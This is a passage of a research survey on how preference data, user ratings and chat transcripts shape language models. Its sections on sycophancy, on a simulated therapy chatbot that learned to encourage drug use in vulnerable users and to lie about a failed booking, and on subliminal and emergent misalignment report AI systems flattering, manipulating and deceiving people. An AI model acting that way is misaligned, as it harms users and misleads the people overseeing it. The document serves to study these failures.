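The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers replaced it with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for counting points and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for judging decisions.

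In a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers also tried asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had earned. The question had no significant effect of that kind, but it significantly shifted people towards judging decisions. Rewording a form can therefore change the answers in a way the developer didn't intend.

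Most of the interventions also helped the program learn a reward function that led to good driving, but training people to count points did not. Trained people's choices fitted the rule better, yet the program learned less from them than from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to limits on what can be inferred from choices that follow the points rule.

This is good evidence that an interface can change recorded preferences without changing the underlying values, but most of the groups were small and nobody compared chatbot answers. The researchers expect the difference between these rules to matter less for single answers than for long sequences of decisions. They also cite studies in which people overrode their own judgement because they knew they were training a system and wanted to teach it certain norms. An annotator who knows what the comparisons are for might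 do the same.

### Lists, jargon and vague answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reward models favour five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for example, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" instead of helping to maintain healthy blood pressure. The language model then rewrote each exaggerated answer back into a plain one, so that both versions were its own rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

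Four reward models, all trained on a public collection of comparisons called Skywork, made a different choice from the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs on average. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. The models also strongly favoured lists, but the rate there was only about 15% because people liked lists too, so this preference is not necessarily a mistake.

To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They describe these as human choices, but Skywork combines several datasets, some built partly with language models, so the figures don't show the taste of a single group of annotators.

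Across the five features, answers with more of a feature got slightly lower human approval in the rewritten pairs (average correlation −0.12) but higher scores from a reward model (+0.36). Part of this difference may arise because the rewritten pairs isolate the feature. In ordinary data, jargon may appear in answers by people who know the subject, so annotators may choose those answers for their content. When both answers have the same content, jargon only makes one of them harder to read, but a reward model that learned to associate jargon with quality will still score that answer higher.

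The test also makes small preferences look large, because it counts only which answer scores higher, not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.18, but a reward model that adds 0.18 for jargon will rank the jargon version first in every pair that is otherwise equal.

Later training can turn that small difference into a strong habit. If a language model starts out equally likely to give either version, the exact solution described earlier would produce the jargon version about 85% of the time with a penalty strength of 0.1. But the reward model may have learned a different value for jargon.

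Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, exaggerated the feature in the rejected answer, and trained the models to keep rejecting it. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched people's preference before the training, which made them favour lists too little.

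Changing the comparisons changed the models' preferences, so developers can use training data to control them. But this result doesn't prove that imbalances in the original data caused the original preferences. To show that, researchers would need to train one reward model on the original data and another on data in which each feature appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers.

### What near-identical answers hide

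Comparisons can also fail to record preferences that annotators do have. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both candidate answers are secular, a religious annotator can only choose the better-written one.

To find out how often models offer such a narrow choice, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers placed people's choices on two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from prioritizing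 economic and physical security to prioritizing individual autonomy.

People in every country varied widely on both scales. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their average scores were on the secular and autonomy sides, a range that matched only 41% of people. The main analysis excludes cases where people chose Llama's default answer, so it may overstate how far people's preferences are from models' answers.

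Asking a model for several answers in the usual way seldom adds variety. On average, 15% of sets of four answers included a traditional one, and 30% included one that emphasised security. When the researchers asked for all four answers in one request and told the model to represent diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

They then tested how much this matters for training. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the annotator and always tried to choose the answer closer to a particular value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. With ordinary candidate answers, the trained models expressed that value barely more than the original models, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the original in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the experiment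 shows whether a model can learn a value from the choices, not whether people would like the result.

Here the tendency towards secular answers comes from the model, not the annotators, who have no chance to correct it in the comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues used the varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so engineers can see how opinions divide. For 44% of comparisons, annotators also explained their choice, which can help distinguish a preference for a value from a preference for clear writing. The method still depends on what the model produces when asked for variety. If none of the four answers reflects a particular outlook, the dataset won't show how many people prefer it.

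### When comparisons carry real preferences

The case for comparisons is strongest when one answer is clearly better, for example because it names the right president. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons are this clear and probably reflect stable preferences. Lambert adds that people find it much easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one. A model can learn from a well-judged pair even if both answers are wrong. He credits RLHF with much of ChatGPT's early success, which would be hard to explain if annotators' choices were mostly noise.

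A choice that varies can still contain information. If someone prefers answer A in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry rule represents this as a reward difference of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable, but they object to treating a weak preference the same as a choice made with no preference or decided by the wording or order of the answers.

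A developer could check for these problems by showing annotators a small share of comparisons twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. Contradictory choices matter little if they occur mainly when the answers are almost equally good, but if they occur in comparisons about harm or politics, the developer has less reason to trust the reward model on those subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small set of repeated items would be useful.

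Some paid work has moved from comparing answers to writing criteria for them. According to 科技迷M, the industry became concerned that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but were not reliable enough. AI companies have since paid professionals to write detailed standards for good work in their fields. On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and lists of what made those answers ideal. Such a list is easier to inspect than thousands of choices, because a reader can see whether it rewards headings or technical terms. But the people writing it may still include the points that are quickest to check, and a model trained to satisfy the list would then learn to favour those points.

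## What models learn from chat transcripts and user ratings

Companies that run chat services store millions of conversations that no annotator has judged. Engineers can train a model to imitate the replies, to treat a user's next message as a correction, or to earn the thumbs-ups and hearts that users leave. In each case a different person produces the record, with different reasons for writing or rating.

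### Copying the best support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a tool that suggested replies to technical-support agents at a large American software company. The records came from agents, most of them in the Philippines, who had answered small-business owners' questions by chat. They had to find the problem, keep a frustrated customer calm and finish quickly. They earned bonuses for hitting targets such as chats per hour, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay.

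The company judged agents by how long their chats took, how many problems they resolved and how many surveyed customers would recommend them. The tool's maker trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on past conversations labelled with outcomes such as handling time and whether the agent had solved the problem. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The maker then used a process similar to RLHF to train the tool to favour replies that showed empathy, supplied the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language. The tool learned, for example, that "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" tends to go with good outcomes. Agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

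Top agents tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, so they avoid fixing the wrong problem. The tool's maker hoped it would learn such habits from examples, because they are hard to write down as rules. There is some evidence that it did. After the tool was introduced, the least skilled agents changed their writing most, and their messages became more like those of the most skilled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this only suggestive, because the topics customers raised may also have changed.

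The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour. The average chat, which had lasted 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter. The share of problems resolved rose from 82% by 1.3 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant, and customers' survey scores hardly changed. Customers wrote in a noticeably warmer tone, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter.

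The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the suggestions may have distracted these agents or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

The tool most clearly served two of the company's aims, speed and courtesy. Its maker trained it for both, so neither is a latent preference. The tool would have a latent preference if it favoured closing a chat over fixing the problem whenever the two conflicted. The results can't show whether it does, because they measure agent and tool together, and a tool that knows the answer also saves time. A better test would collect cases where a quick workaround differs from a lasting repair, and have technicians check which one the tool suggests.

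The tool also changed the agents whose chats would train its successors. During outages, agents who had been using it still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from it, although outages were rare and the estimate is noisy. A hospital can mark which billing codes software suggested, but similar marks on chat replies would miss habits that agents had learned from the tool and now used without it. Top agents also followed more suggestions over time, and their chats are used in later training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the tool during their study, but they worry that it will have fewer original solutions to learn from. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top agents.

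### The next message as a correction

Someone who writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" wants a better plot and probably isn't thinking about training. The message still shows what was wrong with the previous answer, and it costs the company nothing to collect.

For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi read 109 conversations from two public collections and labelled each user message after the first. Later in the conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, most of it negative, such as a correction, a complaint or a rephrased request.

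Praise was rare and less trustworthy. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and the researchers found on reading them that users often praised a chatbot for answering an improper request. In one collection, many of these users were using compliments to try to get the chatbot to break its safety rules. A model trained to earn praise could learn to comply with such requests, although most users never make them.

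Complaints are more useful, but they mostly describe what one person wanted. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once from scratch. A reward model preferred the version based on the complaint 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it couldn't. Training on the rewritten answers helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

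Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from the next message without asking anyone to interpret it. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. The model then goes back over its own reply and calculates how likely each word would have been if it had known about the objection:

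signal for a word = log(probability with the later message) − log(probability without it)

If the objection lowers the probability of "water" from 0.8 to 0.2, the signal is log(0.2) − log(0.8) = −1.39, so training makes the word less likely in that position. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its signal is +0.18 and training makes it slightly more likely.

The researchers applied this to 14,000 real conversations between people and older OpenAI models. One model they trained, Qwen3-8B, improved on all five tests they reported, though most gains were small. For example, its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on a general test of answer quality but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding questions.

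The method depends on how the model itself interprets the user's message. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is false, and the model tends to give in, the signal will favour giving in from the start. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method raises the reward of the user in the conversation, but that user may prefer a false answer. The five tests cover instructions, writing, coding and knowledge, so they don't show whether the model became more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

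*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports larger gains from methods that also learn from users' conversations. The trained models had win rates of 72.6% and 74.0% when people compared them with the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

These methods all miss the users who stop writing. Kleine Buening and colleagues left out about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations available to them because those conversations had no second message. Some of those users had probably got what they needed, while others had given up. This is selective recording again, because the training data come from people who were dissatisfied enough to object but hopeful enough to continue.

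### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. They do this for about one reply in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million of these replies to predict which would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, each with a different weight on predicted hearts. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety, as scored by models trained on annotators' choices. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

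| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also said goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. In one conversation, the most strongly trained version repeatedly wished the user well and signed off while the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version not trained on them.

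People gave hearts at the end of conversations, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned that goodbyes go with hearts, and the chatbot learned to produce goodbyes. It produced more of them as the weight on hearts increased while the other two weights stayed the same, which is good evidence that the hearts were the cause. This is a latent preference, because Meta wanted satisfied users and nobody asked for shorter conversations.

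Hearts also conflicted with safety, since people rarely give one to a refusal, even when refusing is right. Filtering such cases out of the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. The paper's introduction describes the 28% increase as "maintaining helpfulness and safety", but its detailed results show the 16% drop in helpfulness for that version and some loss of safety for both versions. Han and colleagues considered the lower-weight version a healthier balance.

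### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy means flattering or agreeing with users when the facts or their interests call for a different response. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

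By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. On Tuesday OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

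OpenAI's longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which had probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may also have contributed in some cases.

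OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so the evidence for its role is weaker than Meta's evidence about hearts.

The accounts are more informative about why OpenAI released the model. It generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Such trials measure, among other things, the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was therefore partly checking a model trained to please users by asking whether it pleased them. A hospital makes the same mistake when it tests a cost model only against recorded costs.

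OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs data. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

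### How much people reward agreement

A popular explanation of sycophancy is that people like agreement and models learn to agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three public datasets of comparisons between answers. They had a language model rate how far each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to open endorsement, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model matched human judges in about 92% of cases on whether an answer agreed inappropriately.

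The last column of the table covers wrong claims about morals or relationships. It shows how many percentage points more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one.

| People who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Margin when the user was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, Anthropic's early dataset | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
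| Annotators, Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, both answers agreed equally. Excluding these ties, the crowdworkers and the Chatbot Arena users both chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, so users did not generally favor agreement more than paid workers did. But users favored it much more than paid workers did when someone was wrong about a moral or personal question. The three groups saw different prompts and answers, which may explain some of this difference.

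Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't broadly teach flattery, because much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was right. That is reassuring only if the reward model can detect when the user is right. Otherwise, it may learn to reward agreement in general, and later training can amplify that preference. By the same calculation as for jargon, a 59% preference could lead a model to give the more agreeable answer about 97% of the time.

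*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a correction to RLHF that keeps the trained model as close as possible to what RLHF would normally produce, without letting it become more sycophantic than it was before RLHF. This would stop training from adding sycophancy, but it wouldn't remove any that the model already had.

Replacing user ratings with an AI judge doesn't guarantee a less sycophantic model, because the judge's instructions can also lead it to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, such as empathy and social harmony, and trained a small model with judges that emphasised or suppressed them. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points.

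Some of what looks like sycophancy may be good manners. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) point out that acknowledging another person's view helps people talk across a disagreement, but that tests of social sycophancy can count it as a fault. In their experiment, people compared answers with equivalent substance. They preferred the more receptive answers and thought users would be more likely to listen to them. A developer who trained a chatbot to show no warmth could find that people ignore its corrections.

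### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some users reward harmful answers. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, theft and violence.

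The researchers then made only 2% of the users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from background details in the conversation, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else normal advice. At first those details implied that the user was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when they didn't.

Average scores can hide a latent preference like this one when it affects only a small group of users. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, this chatbot scored the same as the original model, presumably because the test questions contained none of the details that triggered the harmful answers.

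The remedies Williams and colleagues tried had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, although it improved scores on safety tests. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In one, the chatbot had learned to claim it had booked a trip when the booking had failed. After filtering, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of travelling.

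These experiments used 2024 models and no real people, and the researchers admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Later evidence from real users supports part of their warning. OpenAI's accounts suggest that ratings can help push a widely used model towards flattery, and Han and colleagues showed that training on users' reactions can give a model a habit nobody wanted. Both effects were milder than in the simulations, and neither company reported whether its model treated easily swayed users differently. But heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users who have come to depend on the chatbot may be especially easy to sway.

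Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Conversations with a different person raised it too, so the models were partly responding to personal talk in general. The study shows that models agree more when they have personal information, but it doesn't show that ratings taught them to exploit it.

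### Whether users know better than annotators

Han and colleagues argue that users' reactions are closer to the real goal than annotators' judgements. An annotator follows guidelines and judges an answer to somebody else's question, while the user knows why they asked. In their data, people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. This is weak evidence of satisfaction, because enthusiastic people may do both, and coming back doesn't show that the chatbot helped.

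The argument is strongest when the user can check the result. Someone who runs code and reports an error knows something that an annotator reading the same code may not. The argument is weaker when the user can't see what happened, as with the failed booking, or when the harm comes later, as with bad advice that feels good. Williams and colleagues point out another advantage of annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

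Meta has since described a more cautious use of reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta took its main reward from trained annotators' choices, because signals from users remained noisy even after heavy filtering. It tried several user signals and kept two, thumbs-ups and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, but used them only to help select example replies for the model to imitate. The paper calls the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question. It covers models released between July 2024 and April 2025, so it may not describe Meta's practice in late 2026, and other companies may work differently.

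Two signals that could both be used to measure user satisfaction can teach a model opposite habits. Heart reactions rewarded goodbyes, whereas a signal based on whether the user writes again would tend to reward replies that keep people talking.

Data from annotators also reflected the company's own aim. Meta wanted people to chat more, and it asked annotators which reply was more engaging. Seven of the eight models it released after launch increased use, by up to 8.8% on a measure of how many people chatted and up to 19.4% on a measure of how much they chatted. Another model scored very well with the reward model for user conversations, but people who used it chatted slightly less than before. It also used far more emojis, which Meta then reduced by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. Since then, Meta has treated an unusually high reward score as a warning sign.

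Developers could ask users to rate the same advice immediately and again a few weeks later, once they know how it turned out. If the most agreeable answers received lower ratings the second time, the difference would show how much immediate ratings overvalue agreement. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is similar, although someone who enjoys flattery may still be satisfied months later.

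## Whether preferences learned from records spread to other behaviour

A hospital might train a language model on its medical coders' work and find that the model, like the coders, chooses the better-paid of two defensible codes. Suppose someone then asks the model to describe a dented car for an insurance claim. If the habit has spread beyond coding, the model will lean towards the description that pays more, even though the hospital's files contained nothing about cars. Otherwise, it will describe the car as it would have if the coders had earned a flat fee.

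Preferences learned from records can spread to other behaviour only in models that can do more than one kind of task. A model that only returns a probability of anaemia has no other behaviour for them to affect. Any further training changes a language model's answers somewhat, so researchers train two copies on data that differ only in the recorder's trait, then test both on something the data don't cover. Many use artificial traits, such as a fondness for owls, because it is easy to check that the training data never mention owls.

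### Choosing between near-identical photographs

Engineers who assemble training data often delete near-duplicates and keep one copy. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of which copy to keep can pass on a preference. They made eight versions of each of 8,000 photographs with human-written captions, slightly varying the cropping, brightness, colour and compression.

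The researchers used copies of a vision-language model, which handles images and text, to curate datasets of captioned photographs. They had trained some copies to answer "owl" when asked about preferred animals, and others to name eight animals equally often. For each photograph, a copy kept the version that made the human caption most probable. Every dataset therefore had the same photographs and captions, and the curation instructions didn't mention owls.

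The researchers trained fresh copies of the model on each selection and asked them, without images, to choose from a list of eight animals. Copies of Qwen3-VL trained on the owl-lovers' selections chose the owl 39.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those trained on the neutral selections. In three other models the increase was only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, or two to five answers out of 384. A more sensitive measure, the probability of "owl" relative to the other answers, rose in all four models.

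Two controls make chance an unlikely explanation. The first used a second set of neutral curators to measure how much two students (the models trained on the selections) differ when neither set of curators has a special preference. The owl effect was more than twice as large as that difference. For the second, the researchers changed the same number of photographs as the owl-lovers had, but at random. Students trained on the owl-lovers' selections favoured owls more than students trained on the random changes in 235 of 240 comparisons.

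However, the effect was narrow. When the question didn't list the options, owl answers didn't consistently increase. Curators trained to say "owl" only half the time had a weaker effect. When the curator and the student came from different base models, none of the four combinations met the researchers' criterion for transfer.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

The owl experiment is a variant of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output contains nothing about the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the original design, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then train a "student" model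 on the rest. The student then names the cat more often than before training when asked for its favourite animal.

In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained one teacher model to choose the panda whenever it saw two animals, and a control teacher to choose it half the time. Both teachers then counted the coloured shapes in a set of pictures and, for each picture, wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count (25 to 49 for four shapes, for example). The researchers kept only pictures for which both teachers had followed the rule, so the two students trained on the teachers' answers differed only in which permitted numbers they learned from.

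The panda-lover's student chose the panda from six animals 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the control teacher's student. This was the largest effect in the study, and it occurred when the teachers always wrote the most probable numbers. When the teachers instead sampled numbers according to their probabilities, the difference fell to 1.6 percentage points. Preferences for features of faces, such as beards or hats, transferred less reliably, and most of the estimates were compatible with no effect.

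Hatami and colleagues explain the transfer by the models' shared starting point. Training a teacher to prefer pandas changes its weights, which also affects the numbers it writes. A student that has the same starting weights as the teacher and learns to imitate those numbers may undergo some of the same changes, including those that produce the preference for pandas.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a standing instruction that began "You are Qwen". At the best setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same instruction, but in only 12.9% when the test used none. They also found no transfer when training adjusted all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on. Kim and colleagues cite a later experiment that did find transfer when all the weights were trained, after adjusting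 the amount of data and the size of the training steps. The claim in Nief and colleagues' title that the effect is an artefact of the add-on is therefore probably too strong.

### How weak signals add up

The panda and owl experiments used data that a biased model had written or selected from specially made copies. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, used existing collections of comparisons between answers, of the kind developers use for RLHF. Their method picks out the comparisons that fit a chosen trait. They describe the trait in an instruction, such as one to answer in Spanish, and calculate how much it changes a model's log-probability of each answer:

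change for an answer = log P(answer, with the instruction) − log P(answer, without it)

score of a comparison = change for the preferred answer − change for the rejected answer

If the instruction raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 0.3 and the rejected answer's by 0.1, the comparison scores 0.2. The researchers keep the highest-scoring comparisons and train a new model on them without the instruction. In one test, the trained model answered in Spanish even though the collection contained no Spanish. Unlike the owl preference, these effects also appeared in student models from other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied the method to a public collection of 740,000 comparisons. Models trained on 25,000 selected comparisons were more sycophantic or more malicious, depending on the trait chosen, than models trained on a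 random subset.

Aden-Ali and colleagues argue that almost every example is slightly correlated, positively or negatively, with any given trait. Suppose each example pushes the model by 0.01 towards the trait or away from it. In a random sample of 25,000, the pushes mostly cancel, leaving a net push of about 1.6. If someone instead selects 25,000 examples that all push towards the trait, the total is 250.

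A recording process would seldom select so cleanly. But if it favoured the trait just enough that 51% of the examples pushed towards it, the pushes would total 5. With a hundred times as many examples, this bias would contribute 500 and chance only about 16. The claim that more data removes the effect of recording habits therefore has the same weakness for traits the records never mention. Real training doesn't just add up pushes, though. When Kim and colleagues went from 16,000 photographs to 40,000 without training for longer, the owl effect became weaker in all three models they tested.

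### Judges that write nothing

Annotators influence a chatbot without writing its answers, and AI judges now do some of the annotation. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a student model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge told to love a particular animal only picked the best and worst lists. Training on those choices made the student favour the judge's animal more, and training on the reversed choices made it favour that animal less. The effect was weakest for pandas.

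Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had judges score a student's invented words or numbers while the student trained to raise its scores. They established that the judge's preference passed to the student in 17 of the 46 combinations of student, judge, task and pair of animals they tested. The transfer disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward on which two judges with different favourite animals disagreed. Some of the transfer happened because judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their favourite animal's name.

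These effects were small. Kim and Choi give the example of a shift that changes the ratio between two animals' probabilities by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge and the student came from different model families.

A preference can also pass from one model to another in a realistic training process. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that after training on comparisons between answers, the open model OLMo 3 gave in to mistaken users 32% of the time, up from 12%. The data contained no clear examples of giving in. Most of the increase came from comparisons in which the preferred answer was always from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. The large model was much more sycophantic than the small one.

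### From insecure code to hostile advice

Unlike the trait in subliminal learning, the narrow fault that leads to emergent misalignment is visible to a reader of the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models on computer code with security flaws, and the models then gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. Similar training data without the flaws did not have this effect.

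Harmless narrow data can also make a model more likely to give malicious answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found this effect when they trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for "out-of-tune recorder solos", but not when they trained a version to express popular tastes. They suggest that the model associates unusual tastes with bad intent, even though the tastes are harmless. If they are right, a record can affect a model through the kind of author it suggests, as well as through its content.

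The spread has limits. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varied considerably between test questions. The model's internal response to a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards. This fits an account in MIT lecture notes, in which such training amplifies a model's existing tendencies rather than giving it entirely new ones. The owl results fit it too, since owl answers increased most in the model that already chose owls most often.

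In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used programs to search for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would make a small model show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. The programs found 6,575 such sets. A model trained on one set of everyday questions unrelated to distress responded to criticism with repeated apologies. Of the sets found, 72% had a detectable effect on all five other models tested.

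People are poor at predicting these side effects. When machine-learning researchers examined a sample of the datasets, they correctly named a behaviour the data induced in 63% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%. Reading a sample of records is therefore a weak safeguard, although these datasets may be harder to judge than most because the search favoured ones whose effects were difficult to predict.

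For the same reason, 6,575 successes don't show how often ordinary data have side effects. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But Ye and colleagues also cite an unintended case. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on data meant to teach business skills, and discovered after release that the data had made the model more dishonest. Anthropic used the finding to improve the next version's training.

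### Explaining the data during training

If a model responds to what its training data suggests about who wrote it, then explaining the data differently should change what the model learns. Inoculation prompting tests this. Engineers add a sentence explaining an unwanted trait to the training examples, then remove it when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues first trained a model on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered later questions in English but still often used capitals. The researchers propose that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

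The same approach worked on the insecure code. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" added to the training examples, the model still learned to write flawed code but gave far fewer malicious answers elsewhere. Telling the model that its code often contained subtle errors also worked. A placebo of similar length and wording that mentioned code but no errors did not, so the added text has to describe the trait.

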